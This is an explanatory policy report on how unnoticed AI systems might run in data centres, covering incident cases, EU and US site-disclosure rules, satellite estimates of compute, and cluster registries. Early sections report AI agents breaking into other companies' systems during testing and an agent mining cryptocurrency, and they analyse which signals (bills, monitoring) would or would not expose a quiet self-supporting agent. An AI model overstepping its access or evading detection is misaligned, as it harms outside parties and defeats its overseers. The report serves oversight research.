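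According to the technical report, OpenAI's staff had reported by 23 July that every job using the research model's family was shut down. They later found another version from the same family, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. Finding and stopping it took six more days, even though the whole company was already working on the incident with outside security experts.

### Bills, complaints and alarms

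These cases suggest that people discover an unwanted system when it produces an unexpected bill or harms somebody outside. If so, a system that covered its own costs and harmed nobody would not be discovered in either of these ways. The table compares the cases with enough detail to test this hypothesis.

| Case | What ran | For how long | Who bore the cost | Who noticed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
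| Comatose servers | Nothing useful | At least six months | The owners | Users of TSO Logic's software | A deliberate search |
| Three-person agency | Claude, for thieves | One day | The agency, at first | The agency | The bill |
| Software company | Gemini, for a thief | Two days | The company, at first | The company | The bill |
| Jesse Davies | Gemini, for a thief | Overnight | Davies, at first | Davies | The bill |
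| Idle prototype | Gemini, for a thief | About 40 minutes | The project's owner, at first | Google | A sudden spike in use |
| DN42 | Oversized servers for a scan | About a day | The operator | DN42's members, then the operator | The agent's own request, then the bill |
| ROME | Cryptocurrency mining | Unknown | The developers | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Forbidden network traffic |
| OpenAI's test | Agents breaking into other systems | About eight weeks after the first sighting | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Staff and security tools at both companies | Alerts, an outage and the intrusion |

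The hypothesis is right about bills, which alerted the person paying in four of the eight cases. It is weaker on harm to outsiders, which was decisive at most once, at Hugging Face, and even there OpenAI's investigation began with an alert on its own network. The hypothesis also leaves out automated monitoring, which can expose a system even when the bill is paid and nobody is harmed. Monitoring caught ROME and the thief on the idle prototype before any outsider had complained.

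But the monitoring caught activity that was forbidden or sudden, and the activity of an agent that worked steadily and contacted only permitted machines would be neither. The comatose servers are the closest match in the table, since their owners kept paying and nobody complained. They lasted at least six months, until someone looked for them. A working agent would leave more traces than an idle server, so this comparison probably makes hiding look easier than it is.

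Whether a bill comes as a surprise also depends on how much the customer normally spends. Eight H100s cost about $526 a day at October's index price, which the three-person agency could hardly have missed. Anthropic's lease in Kentucky works out at about $2.6 million a day before counting any chips, and $526 is 0.02% of that. Bills are therefore more likely to expose unnoticed computing at small customers than at the big AI companies, which have far more computing power for an unnoticed system to use.

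### The cases nobody found

Somebody discovered and published every case in the table, so the table is biased towards systems that are easier to notice. Undiscovered cases can't be counted, and they probably differ from the known ones. As an invented example, if 100 noisy systems each had a 90% chance of discovery within a year and 100 quiet ones each had a 5% chance, people would find about 90 noisy systems and 5 quiet ones in that year. Quiet systems would make up about 5% of the known cases but half of the real total.

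Publicity adds a second bias. Someone with a ruinous bill has a good reason to post about it, because the provider may agree to reduce the charge. The owner of the idle prototype, for example, was asking Google for a billing review. A company that finds a harmless agent left over from an old project will probably just turn it off.

The lack of known cases is still mild evidence that AI systems supporting themselves with no human in charge are rare. If there were a great many, some would presumably be careless enough for people to find them, yet none of the AI systems in the table had supported itself at all. However, people have only recently begun giving agents the access they would need to do so.

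More cases tend to emerge once people have a reason to look. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's review found a few more accounts that its models had accessed during other tests.

Koomey and Taylor's method is better for estimating how common the problem is. They measured every server in their sample, not only those that had caused trouble, so they could report a percentage. A similar study of AI would list every job running on a set of clusters and ask a named person to explain each one. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

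## Why public attention stops at land, electricity and water

Data centres became a major political controversy in 2025 and 2026, but hardly any of it concerns what the computers do. People argue about where the centres are built, who pays for their electricity, how much water they use and how much noise they make.

Public opposition can delay or block data centres. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* cites an estimate that 48 American projects worth at least $156 billion stalled or were blocked in 2025. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in the November 2026 elections, American voters approved dozens of ballot measures to limit AI infrastructure. That same week, more than 100 groups were preparing protests in 15 European countries to demand a moratorium on new projects. *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash*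 (Jahangir, 2026) lists the issues as energy, water, labour conditions and who gets a say in where the sites go.

Even people who want data centres to disclose more mostly ask about electricity and water. AlgorithmWatch reports that Democratic senators in the United States have demanded figures on electricity use, and that dozens of investors have asked for water and energy data from each site. None of these demands concerns who rents the chips or what runs on them, though the examples aren't a systematic sample.

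It is reasonable for a data centre's neighbours to focus on land, electricity and water. They can hear the cooling fans and read their electricity bills, and the building will stand there for decades, whereas the work inside can move to another state overnight. Someone in Abilene has no more at stake in what OpenAI's models do there than someone in Paris does, so a planning meeting in Abilene is a strange place to raise the subject. This means, though, that the people pushing hardest for data centres to disclose more aren't asking for the information that would expose an AI system running unnoticed.

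### What European operators have to report

Europe is a good place to see how much disclosure would help, because operators there must already report on individual sites. The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires member states to make operators publish information about their energy performance, with an exception for trade secrets. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which implements the directive, sets out the details.

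The regulation covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand, meaning the combined rated draw of their servers, storage and network equipment. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so about 50 such servers, with 400 chips in total, would reach the threshold. Operators had to submit their first reports by 15 September 2024. Later reports are due every 15 May and cover the previous calendar year.

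| Subject | What operators report | What it reveals about the work |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, owner, operator, location, type of data centre and opening date | Whether the operator serves itself or outside customers |
| Reliability | Spare power and cooling equipment, battery capacity | Nothing |
| Size | Installed IT power demand, total floor area, computer room floor area | The most power the machines could use |
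| Energy | Total use, use by IT equipment, back-up generation, renewable energy | How much electricity the machines used in a year |
| Water | Total water and drinking water taken in | Nothing |
| Heat and cooling | Waste heat reused and its temperature, cooling settings, local climate, refrigerants | Nothing |
| Computing and storage | Capacity of servers and storage equipment | How much the machines could do |
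| Data traffic | Bandwidth and volume of data, in and out | How much data moved, but not what it was |

The Commission uses these figures to calculate four ratios, which cover power efficiency, water efficiency, heat reuse and the share of renewable energy.

None of this shows what a site's computers are running. The traffic figures come closest, because a site that uses a lot of power and moves little data is more likely to be training a model than streaming films, but they support only a guess about a whole building over a whole year. One eight-chip server running nonstop would account for about 0.01% of the electricity at a site whose computers draw 100 megawatts. If someone had started it in January 2026, its electricity use would first be included in a report due in May 2027, and only as part of the annual total.

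The figure for computing capacity could be misleadingly low for a building full of AI chips. When the rules were still a draft, DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, pointed out that the proposed server test doesn't capture the performance of accelerators, the chips that do most AI work.

EUDCA, the European data centre trade association, says that operators generally can't access the computing and traffic data they are supposed to report. This is most obvious in colocation, where customers install their own machines in someone else's building. The regulation allows the building's operator to collect its customers' figures through an anonymous internal system, so the operator needn't learn which figures belong to which customer.

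Only about 770 data centres, or 36% of those eligible, had reported by April 2026, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026). The Commission considered only 80% of the submitted data accurate and reliable. The Journal Investigates found that Ireland had missed the first two reporting rounds, although data centres use about half the electricity in the Dublin area.

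### How figures for individual sites became confidential

The Commission and national governments can see each site's report, but the public gets only national and EU totals. In its first draft, in December 2023, the Commission already said that it would publish the data in aggregated form, but it didn't say what would happen if a journalist or a neighbour requested one site's figures under freedom of information law.

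Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE wanted to prevent such requests from succeeding. In January 2024 both proposed the same new paragraph, requiring the Commission and member states to keep all the reported information confidential. DIGITALEUROPE said it was worried about requests from "competitors and NGOs". The final regulation, adopted in March, contains a nearly identical paragraph.

The Commission limited the paragraph to "individual data centres" and left out the calculated ratios, which the lobbyists had also wanted to cover. It also rejected a proposal to erase each site's data within two years. But the second sentence of the adopted paragraph matches the lobbyists' proposal almost word for word. Both classify the reports as "confidential information affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners of data centres" and cite the same exceptions in the EU's access laws.

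When Schmidt and Joyner reported this in April 2026 for Investigate Europe, a journalism cooperative, the Commission denied "ad verbatim copy-pasting of industry lobbying". Its spokeswoman acknowledged using parts of stakeholders' proposals, but said the Commission had kept its original intention of respecting business secrets, according to The Star's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026).

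The Commission is right that it never planned to publish individual sites' figures, but the new paragraph changed how officials must handle requests for them. Without it, an official who received a request would have had to consider whether releasing that particular figure would do harm. The paragraph removed that judgment by making every figure for every site confidential. In early 2025 a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them that they were "obliged to keep confidential" all such information.

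AlgorithmWatch reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the German trade association Bitkom have also lobbied Germany to treat site data as a business secret, citing the need to harmonise with EU law.

### The challenge under the Aarhus Convention

Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, tested the rule by requesting the full set of indicators in all 27 member states and asking the Commission for a sample. Its *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes the response as a "wall of silence".

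In September 2026 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports complained to the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention, a treaty the EU joined in 2005 that gives people a right to environmental information. The newsroom's *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that residents can't take a meaningful part in decisions about data centres without knowing how much power and water each one uses.

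The complaint has a good legal basis. The convention lets authorities withhold commercially confidential information, but they must interpret that exception narrowly and weigh it against the public interest. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, an analysis by a group of British barristers, cites an EU Court of Justice ruling that authorities must do this case by case. The Aarhus committee has also ruled against a Slovak nuclear authority for declaring whole categories of information secret, which the Commission's paragraph seems to do as well.

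The Commission can reply that the directive itself protects trade secrets and calls for a database with aggregated figures. That is a reason to withhold some of the data, but a poor argument for withholding all of it. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the paragraph could violate EU transparency rules.

However, winning the complaint might not achieve much. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible and would rule on its substance later. The committee has already found the EU in breach of the convention five times, and two of those cases remain open, according to Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate*.

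In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission, which was revising the rules, to delete the paragraph (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The Commission had already signalled that it meant to keep the paragraph largely intact.

Instead, the Commission proposed a public label in September. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) says the first ones should appear in 2027, if the Parliament and member states don't object. The label will grade each site from A to G. Under a March draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the energy grade depends on power usage effectiveness (PUE):

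PUE = total energy used by the site ÷ energy used by its IT equipment

A site with a PUE of 1.15 or less gets an A. If a site's computers use 1 megawatt and everything else uses 0.15, its PUE is 1.15. A site that uses 1,000 megawatts for computers and 150 for everything else has the same PUE and also gets an A, although it uses a thousand times as much electricity. Lighthouse Reports objects to the label for this reason.

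PUE also doesn't measure whether the computers do anything useful. A data centre full of the comatose servers that Koomey and Taylor studied could have a good PUE, because the electricity they waste counts as energy used by IT equipment. Switching them off could even worsen the PUE if the cooling system kept using nearly as much power.

### Secrecy deals with American towns

In the United States, the argument over secrecy has centred on non-disclosure agreements between developers and local governments. A company looking for a site asks officials to sign one before it reveals its plans. The officials can then negotiate over land, electricity and taxes without residents knowing which company is coming. The company avoids alerting rivals and landowners, and opponents have less time to organise.

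By August 2026 states had started to ban this kind of secrecy, according to Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers*, which also mentions shell companies and code names. The biggest companies have also begun to give it up. Cooter (2026), in *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans*, reports that Microsoft announced in March that it would stop using NDAs when choosing and developing sites, and that Google later did the same.

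Amazon and Meta have promised less. In October Amazon said it would disclose more about its energy and water use, but Cooter reports only that Amazon would consider a moratorium on asking officials to sign NDAs. Meta said it was reviewing its use of NDAs after criticism of its secrecy over Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana.

OpenAI made the most detailed promises, two days after the November elections. It said it would not use NDAs, would publish construction plans and noise projections before building, and would name a local contact for each project. It also asked lawmakers to limit other developers' use of NDAs. But Deutscher notes that OpenAI will seek "narrow protections" for security information, trade secrets and "proprietary or competitively sensitive information". The last category could include who uses a cluster and what for.

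These changes should help residents learn earlier who wants to build next door, but they reveal little about what happens after the building opens. They provide a named local contact for the site, but not a person responsible for each system running in it. A ban on NDAs with officials doesn't affect confidentiality between companies, so a developer could still leave its tenant's name out of an announcement, as Crusoe did at Abilene.

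A town also has little leverage once it has approved a project. Before then, it can ask about traffic, noise and water, but the operator's customers and the computing jobs they run will change many times after approval. Even a truthful answer about the planned workload could be out of date within a month.

### The case for and against publishing site data

Publishing each site's annual electricity and water use would help neighbours check the promises a developer made to them. It would also make dirty sites easier to tell from clean ones. People trying to work out where AI computing happens could check their estimates against the measured figures.

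The current secrecy is also incomplete. On 3 December 2026, Investigate Europe and its partners published a database of about 2,900 data centres in 32 countries, including about 800 that are only planned. They spent a year assembling it from planning documents, company statements, commercial sources and satellite images (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026, *Revealed*). The database covers more than twice as many active sites as had reported to the EU by April, though it includes more countries and its energy and water figures are estimates. A well-funded competitor could do similar work, so the confidentiality rule mostly protects companies from people with less time and money.

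Companies have some reasonable objections. Microsoft told the Commission that electricity and traffic figures would show competitors where demand was growing and where to invest. It also warned that attackers who knew a site's total bandwidth would know how much traffic they needed to overwhelm it. DIGITALEUROPE argued that competitors could work out a company's hardware and services from its number of equipment racks, especially in combination with other figures.

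The bandwidth argument is plausible. The argument that publishing annual electricity use would help attackers is much weaker, since anyone choosing a target can already see which buildings are very large. As Landmark Chambers points out, the Commission relied on commercial interests, not security, when it wrote the confidentiality paragraph.

Schmidt and Joyner also heard from people close to the Commission that publication might lead operators to stop reporting. That could happen, but nearly two thirds of eligible operators weren't reporting even when promised secrecy. Fines would probably increase compliance more than confidentiality has.

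The Commission refused an earlier request, citing the confidentiality paragraph. In February 2026, Papaevangelou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, proposed a compromise and asked for data on Greek sites with the names removed. Replacing names with numbers would protect companies reasonably well in a country with hundreds of large data centres, but less well in a country with only a few, because anyone who knew roughly how big each one was could match the figures to the buildings.

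On balance, there is a strong case for publishing annual energy and water totals, and a weaker one for publishing bandwidth or detailed equipment counts. Officials could decide figure by figure, as the Aarhus Convention seems to require. But even complete publication would only tell the public more about how much electricity data centres use, not which computing jobs they run.

### Why so few people ask what is running

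Secrecy explains only part of the lack of scrutiny, because European regulators have never collected information about workloads and so have none to withhold. The table distinguishes between reasons that might justify withholding information from the public and reasons that might justify withholding it from a regulator. Its judgements assume that the regulator is legally bound to confidentiality and stores its data securely.

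| Reason for limited scrutiny | Does it justify secrecy towards the public? | Does it justify secrecy towards a regulator? |
|---|---|---|
| Divided legal powers | No | No, but a regulator needs authority to ask |
| Customer privacy | Usually | Not for basic records of who rented what; the contents of jobs need more protection |
| Trade secrets | Sometimes, case by case | No |
| Physical security | For some details, such as bandwidth or sensitive government sites | Rarely |
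| Competition for investment | No | No |
| Lack of technical staff | No | No, but it limits what a regulator can do with the answers |
| No visible victim | No | No |

The division of powers between authorities is probably the most underrated of these reasons. A planning department deals with buildings, an energy regulator with electricity and a water authority with water. Officials who ask questions outside their remit can expect an objection. DIGITALEUROPE raised one when it argued that data storage, processing and traffic had no connection to energy performance and were outside the scope of an energy law. It was lobbying for less disclosure, but it had a point, because a law about saving electricity is poorly suited to finding out what AI systems are doing.

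Customer privacy is a better reason for secrecy than most. A hospital that rents servers has a right to expect that its patients' records will stay private, and even its choice of supplier may be sensitive. But a regulator could learn that the hospital rents 200 chips without seeing any records. It is technically harder to check what kind of job the chips are running while keeping its contents private.

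The trade secret and security arguments are about information reaching rivals or attackers, not regulators. Companies can still worry about leaks, and DIGITALEUROPE's proposal to erase the data within two years would have reduced that risk. But the EU's energy rules already give the Commission and national governments each site's figures while keeping them from everyone else, so the companies have in effect accepted confidential reporting for energy.

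A blanket secrecy rule is hard to defend for water and electricity use, which affects the neighbours. A similar rule might make sense for a confidential register of large AI workloads, because companies would be more willing to describe their work if competitors couldn't request the answers. People who want oversight of both resource use and AI workloads may therefore oppose secrecy in one law and support it in another.

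Governments hesitate to ask what data centres run because they are competing for investment, but that doesn't justify their hesitation. The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years, and Schmidt and Joyner put the expected investment at €176 billion over the next five years. A government that demands this information may worry that the next data centre will be built in a neighbouring country. Common EU rules would reduce that worry, though companies could still build outside the EU.

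Staffing is harder to judge from the public record. Energy officials can tell whether an electricity figure looks wrong, and the Commission has already found a fifth of the reported data unreliable. Checking whether a cluster is doing what its owner says takes people who understand AI training and inference, and AI companies can pay them far more than a regulator can. Workload reports would be of little use without anyone qualified to check them.

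The lack of a visible victim may matter most to politicians. A family whose electricity bill has doubled can speak at a public meeting, and a journalist can photograph a dry river. An unnoticed AI system on a paid account may harm nobody for months, and anyone it eventually harms could live on another continent and not know which data centre it ran in. Even Hugging Face, which has its own security team, couldn't tell whose agents had broken in.

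## Finding data centres and estimating their computing power

Anyone who wants to know what data centres are running first needs a list of them, with each site's location, owner and approximate computing power. Researchers can compile one from satellite images and public documents, or a government can order owners to report what they have. As of late 2026, Epoch AI publishes estimates for 99 AI data centres, while no government in the US, the EU or the UK seems to keep a register of AI clusters.

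### How Epoch AI finds a site

The search often starts with a news story. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also describes lucky finds, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites the researchers came across while looking for part of a Meta data centre in a business park.

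From above, a data centre looks a lot like a warehouse, but the combination of cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation sets it apart. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are too blurry for counting fans but frequent enough to show when builders cleared the land and put the roofs on. To count fans, Epoch AI buys images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. It sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to tell whether a site is operating. Moving objects leave coloured smears in some satellite images, and Epoch AI relied partly on such smears over the cooling fans at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia.

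Permits provide details that the images can't. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air quality permit, which gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, so the generators' total capacity is a rough guide to the site's power. The estimate is becoming less reliable at the largest sites, where backup capacity can be much lower than peak demand. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the owner's name, but some local governments don't put them online.

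### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much computing it serves. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a statistical model. The model estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. The researchers then calculate the site's IT power:

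IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the whole site's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies, unless it has better evidence.

One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model put their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what the water flow in a permit document implied. At other sites, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of Epoch AI's reference figures. These checks probably overstate the model's accuracy, since Epoch AI tuned it using the same reference data. More generally, Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 100 megawatts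 probably has between 71 and 140.

The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings are harder to assess because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips.

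For these reasons, Epoch AI compares several kinds of evidence where it can. Its six sources for the Abilene campus gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147. Other researchers would have trouble repeating all of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI has published its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images.

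### From megawatts to FLOP per second

Colossus 2 is a good example because its owner has published some of the numbers. In August 2026 Epoch AI put its IT power at 946 megawatts. The estimate has since risen to 1,246, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives a fuller breakdown for the earlier figure. The conversion takes four steps:

1. Divide by 1.14, Epoch AI's allowance for IT equipment other than the AI servers. That leaves 830 megawatts for the servers.
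2. Divide by 1.9 kilowatts, the power of one chip plus its share of the server around it. That gives about 437,000 chips.
3. Multiply by 5 × 10^15, the most 8-bit operations that one of these chips can do per second. (Eight-bit numbers are short, imprecise ones that suit AI training.) The total is about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP per second.
4. Divide by 1.979 × 10^15, the equivalent figure for an H100. The site has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s.

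The 1.9 kilowatts comes from a document that SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public. The filing lists 440,000 processors in three batches, with about 830 megawatts of power in total. Nvidia's naming makes the count ambiguous, because a "GB200" can mean either one chip or a unit containing two. The power figure shows that each processor listed is one chip. If each were two, each chip would have only 0.95 kilowatts, less than the chip alone needs at full load.

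Multiplying the filing's 830 megawatts by 1.14 gives 946, so Epoch AI's estimate evidently started with the company's figure. The images served as a check. The visible cooling equipment suggested about 850 megawatts of IT power and the power supply about 900, both within roughly 10% of the final estimate. That's encouraging for estimating power from outside evidence. But most data centre owners aren't preparing to sell shares, so researchers usually don't have a filing like this one.

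When the owner hasn't disclosed which chips it uses, Epoch AI infers them from its estimates of which companies have bought which chips, assuming that a chip goes into use about three months after its sale. A wrong guess about the chips can affect the estimate of computing power more than an error in the power estimate. The table uses figures from the Colossus 2 page and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *Huawei Horinger*, which covers the site in Inner Mongolia.

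| Site | Chips | IT power (megawatts) | Computing power (in H100s) | H100s per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 810 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

Someone who knew only Horinger's electrical power and assumed it used the same chips as Colossus 2 would overestimate its computing power by a factor of about two and a half.

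All these figures are theoretical maximums. Epoch AI estimates that the data centres it covers typically draw an average of 60–80% of their power capacity, and even a busy chip rarely reaches the number of operations per second listed on its data sheet.

### Where the estimates disagree

Colossus 2 is probably the most closely watched AI data centre in the world, but researchers still disagree about how many chips it has. Cleanview, which also tracks data centres by satellite, estimates roughly 550,000, a quarter more than the 440,000 in the filing. Some of the difference could be due to timing, since the site keeps growing.

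Rankings of the largest data centres also differ. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI found that Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, was the first to reach a gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked the site fourth. SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, so the public can't see what accounts for the difference. Epoch AI's own ranking can change within a month. On 6 November, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2, but by the end of the month Colossus 2 was ahead by about 200 megawatts.

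Satellite images are even less useful for identifying who uses a site. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, as users of Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI, but it learned this from reports of the companies' deals.

### The register that the United States nearly had

A government can ask data centre operators about their computing power instead of estimating it by counting cooling fans. The United States came closest to a register of AI clusters under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Under the order, the Commerce Department had to require two kinds of report.

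The first kind was about models. A company had to report on its training and safety tests if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The second was about hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, its location and its total computing power. Until the department set its own definition, a cluster was large enough if it met these conditions:

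- its machines were together in one data centre
- network links faster than 100 gigabits per second connected them
- it had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

Counting 8-bit operations, that is about 50,000 H100s, or 20,000 of the newer chips in Colossus 2. But the order didn't specify how precise the operations had to be, and an H100 does half as many 16-bit operations per second, so on a 16-bit count the threshold would have been about 100,000 H100s. At 946 megawatts, Colossus 2 was at 22 times the threshold on the 8-bit count.

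A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations if it ran at its theoretical maximum. At a more realistic 40% of the maximum, it would need 29 days. The government would therefore have known from the cluster reports who could complete a reportable training run in about a month.

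In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required the reports every quarter. It kept the 10^26 and 10^20 thresholds but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finalised the rule.

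A register like this would have had a big advantage over Epoch AI's database, because owners know exactly how many chips they have, but it would have depended on owners telling the truth. The two methods work best together. For example, an inspector would have good reason to visit an address that has a substation and several hundred cooling fans but is missing from the register.

### What governments count in 2026

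Existing and planned official lists of data centres mostly cover electricity. On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of every American data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of IT power. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects about 1,400 respondents, each spending nearly nine hours on the form. At the agency's hourly rate, that comes to about $830 each, a trivial cost for a company that runs a data centre.

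The survey would fill a gap, because EIA says that no source measures data centres' electricity use comprehensively. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* puts that use at 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total, but it had to take the figure from a national laboratory's report. In March, EIA (2026) started three voluntary pilot studies and identified 196 companies to ask. The following month it told two senators that it planned a mandatory survey, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). Voltgrid News found nothing in the November notice about whether companies would have to answer. EIA wants to start the survey in 2027 but still needs federal approval for the form.

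Even a mandatory survey would be a poor tool for overseeing AI. EIA would collect the answers under a 2018 confidentiality law that limits identifiable answers to statistical use, and it would publish only totals. EIA could therefore have the best list of data centres in the country but be unable to tell another agency that a site was missing from that agency's list.

Grid operators are starting to keep lists as well. PJM, which manages the grid in 13 states, proposed a registry of new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts. It would record their location, their service area and whether they have their own power supply, according to Aton (2026) in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*. The registry was part of a plan to cut off large customers during shortages. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that federal regulators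 rejected most of that plan in October. The registry seems to have survived, as 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that the regulators approved it. The article adds that on 1 December Congress passed an act requiring EIA to include computing sites in Form 861, its existing annual survey of electricity companies.

A grid operator's list may leave out some of the biggest sites because they generate their own power. Cleanview's account of Colossus 2, based partly on an image from May 2026, says that the site had no utility power and ran on its own supply. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest proposals are for AI campuses of several gigawatts with their own off-grid power. Campuses of that size would still be easy to see from space.

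The EU's energy reports cover individual sites but not clusters or the jobs they run. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to notify the Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but this produces a list of models, not machines. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, is meant to protect data centres from attacks and failures. It would regulate those of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if a company runs the site only for itself.

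Chinese officials presumably have their own list of the country's data centres. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, reports that China had 633 large and "hyperscale" data centres and 60 "intelligent computing" centres in 2023, but there doesn't seem to be a public register of their chips. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites then in Epoch AI's database were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. In an earlier dataset, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), China had 15% of the computing power covered and the United States had 75%. Both datasets are better evidence about American sites than about China's share of the world total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using its computing power without a credible estimate.

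### How large a site could stay unlisted

Each list includes only data centres of at least a minimum size. The table converts each minimum into a number of chips and the time a site of that size would need for a training run of 10^26 operations. It assumes the same mix of chips as Colossus 2, at about 2.15 kilowatts of IT power each, running at 40% of their theoretical maximum.

| List | Smallest site it covers | Chips at that size | Time to do 10^26 operations |
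|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reports | 0.5 megawatts of IT power | 230 | 6.8 years |
| EIA's proposed survey | 1 megawatt of IT power | 470 | 3.4 years |
| PJM's registry | 50 megawatts in total, or about 42 of IT power | 19,000 | 30 days |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^20 operations per second, or about 43 megawatts of IT power | 20,000 | 29 days |
| Epoch AI's database | Roughly 100 megawatts of IT power when complete | 47,000 | 12 days |

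PJM chose its 50-megawatt threshold for the grid's sake, but with current chips it nearly matches the executive order's threshold for clusters. A grid registry could therefore serve as a crude list of large new AI clusters, if AI regulators had access to it. The match won't last, because each generation of chips does more computing per megawatt.

A site just below Epoch AI's usual minimum could do a training run of the size covered by the order in about two weeks. Such a site would be visible locally, since it would have a substation and would probably annoy some neighbours. Epoch AI also includes some smaller sites, especially outside the United States. Still, it's possible that nobody has identified the site as an AI data centre or estimated its computing power.

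By comparing its public database with estimates of worldwide chip sales, Epoch AI calculates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. This comparison doesn't show where the missing computing power is. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave the coverage as 44%, with 86 sites. Adding 13 sites since then has barely raised the share, presumably because companies keep installing chips at sites not in the database.

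### One server in a listed data centre

An inventory of data centres is good for finding large computing clusters. A cluster of 20,000 current chips needs about 43 megawatts, and the equipment to power and cool it is hard to hide from satellites. But many of the systems people worry about would be far smaller, and could run in a data centre that every inventory already includes.

At a site whose computers draw 100 megawatts, a server with eight H100s uses 0.01% of the power (10 kilowatts out of 100,000). Eight newer chips would draw about 15 kilowatts, or 0.015%. Even a system that needed twelve H100 servers, the top of the range that one researcher guessed for a leading model, would use only 0.12%. Epoch AI's estimate for the site could easily be 40 megawatts too low, which is the power drawn by 4,000 H100 servers. Even an exact electricity meter would hardly help to detect one server, since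 the site's consumption rises and falls by far more than 10 kilowatts as jobs start and stop.

Counting servers and chips more accurately wouldn't reveal an AI system that nobody knows about. If an owner truthfully reports 10,000 servers and 80,000 chips, and an inspector counts every one, the total will be correct even though one of those servers is running the unnoticed system.

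## Checking who rents the computing power

An inspector who has found a data centre can ask the compute provider for a list of its customers, but the names may not show who is in control. Banks have the same problem with accounts, so most countries require them by law to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Several proposals would require companies that rent out AI chips to do the same. As of December 2026, US law applies parts of this idea to American chips abroad and very little of it to chips in the US.

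### How a check works

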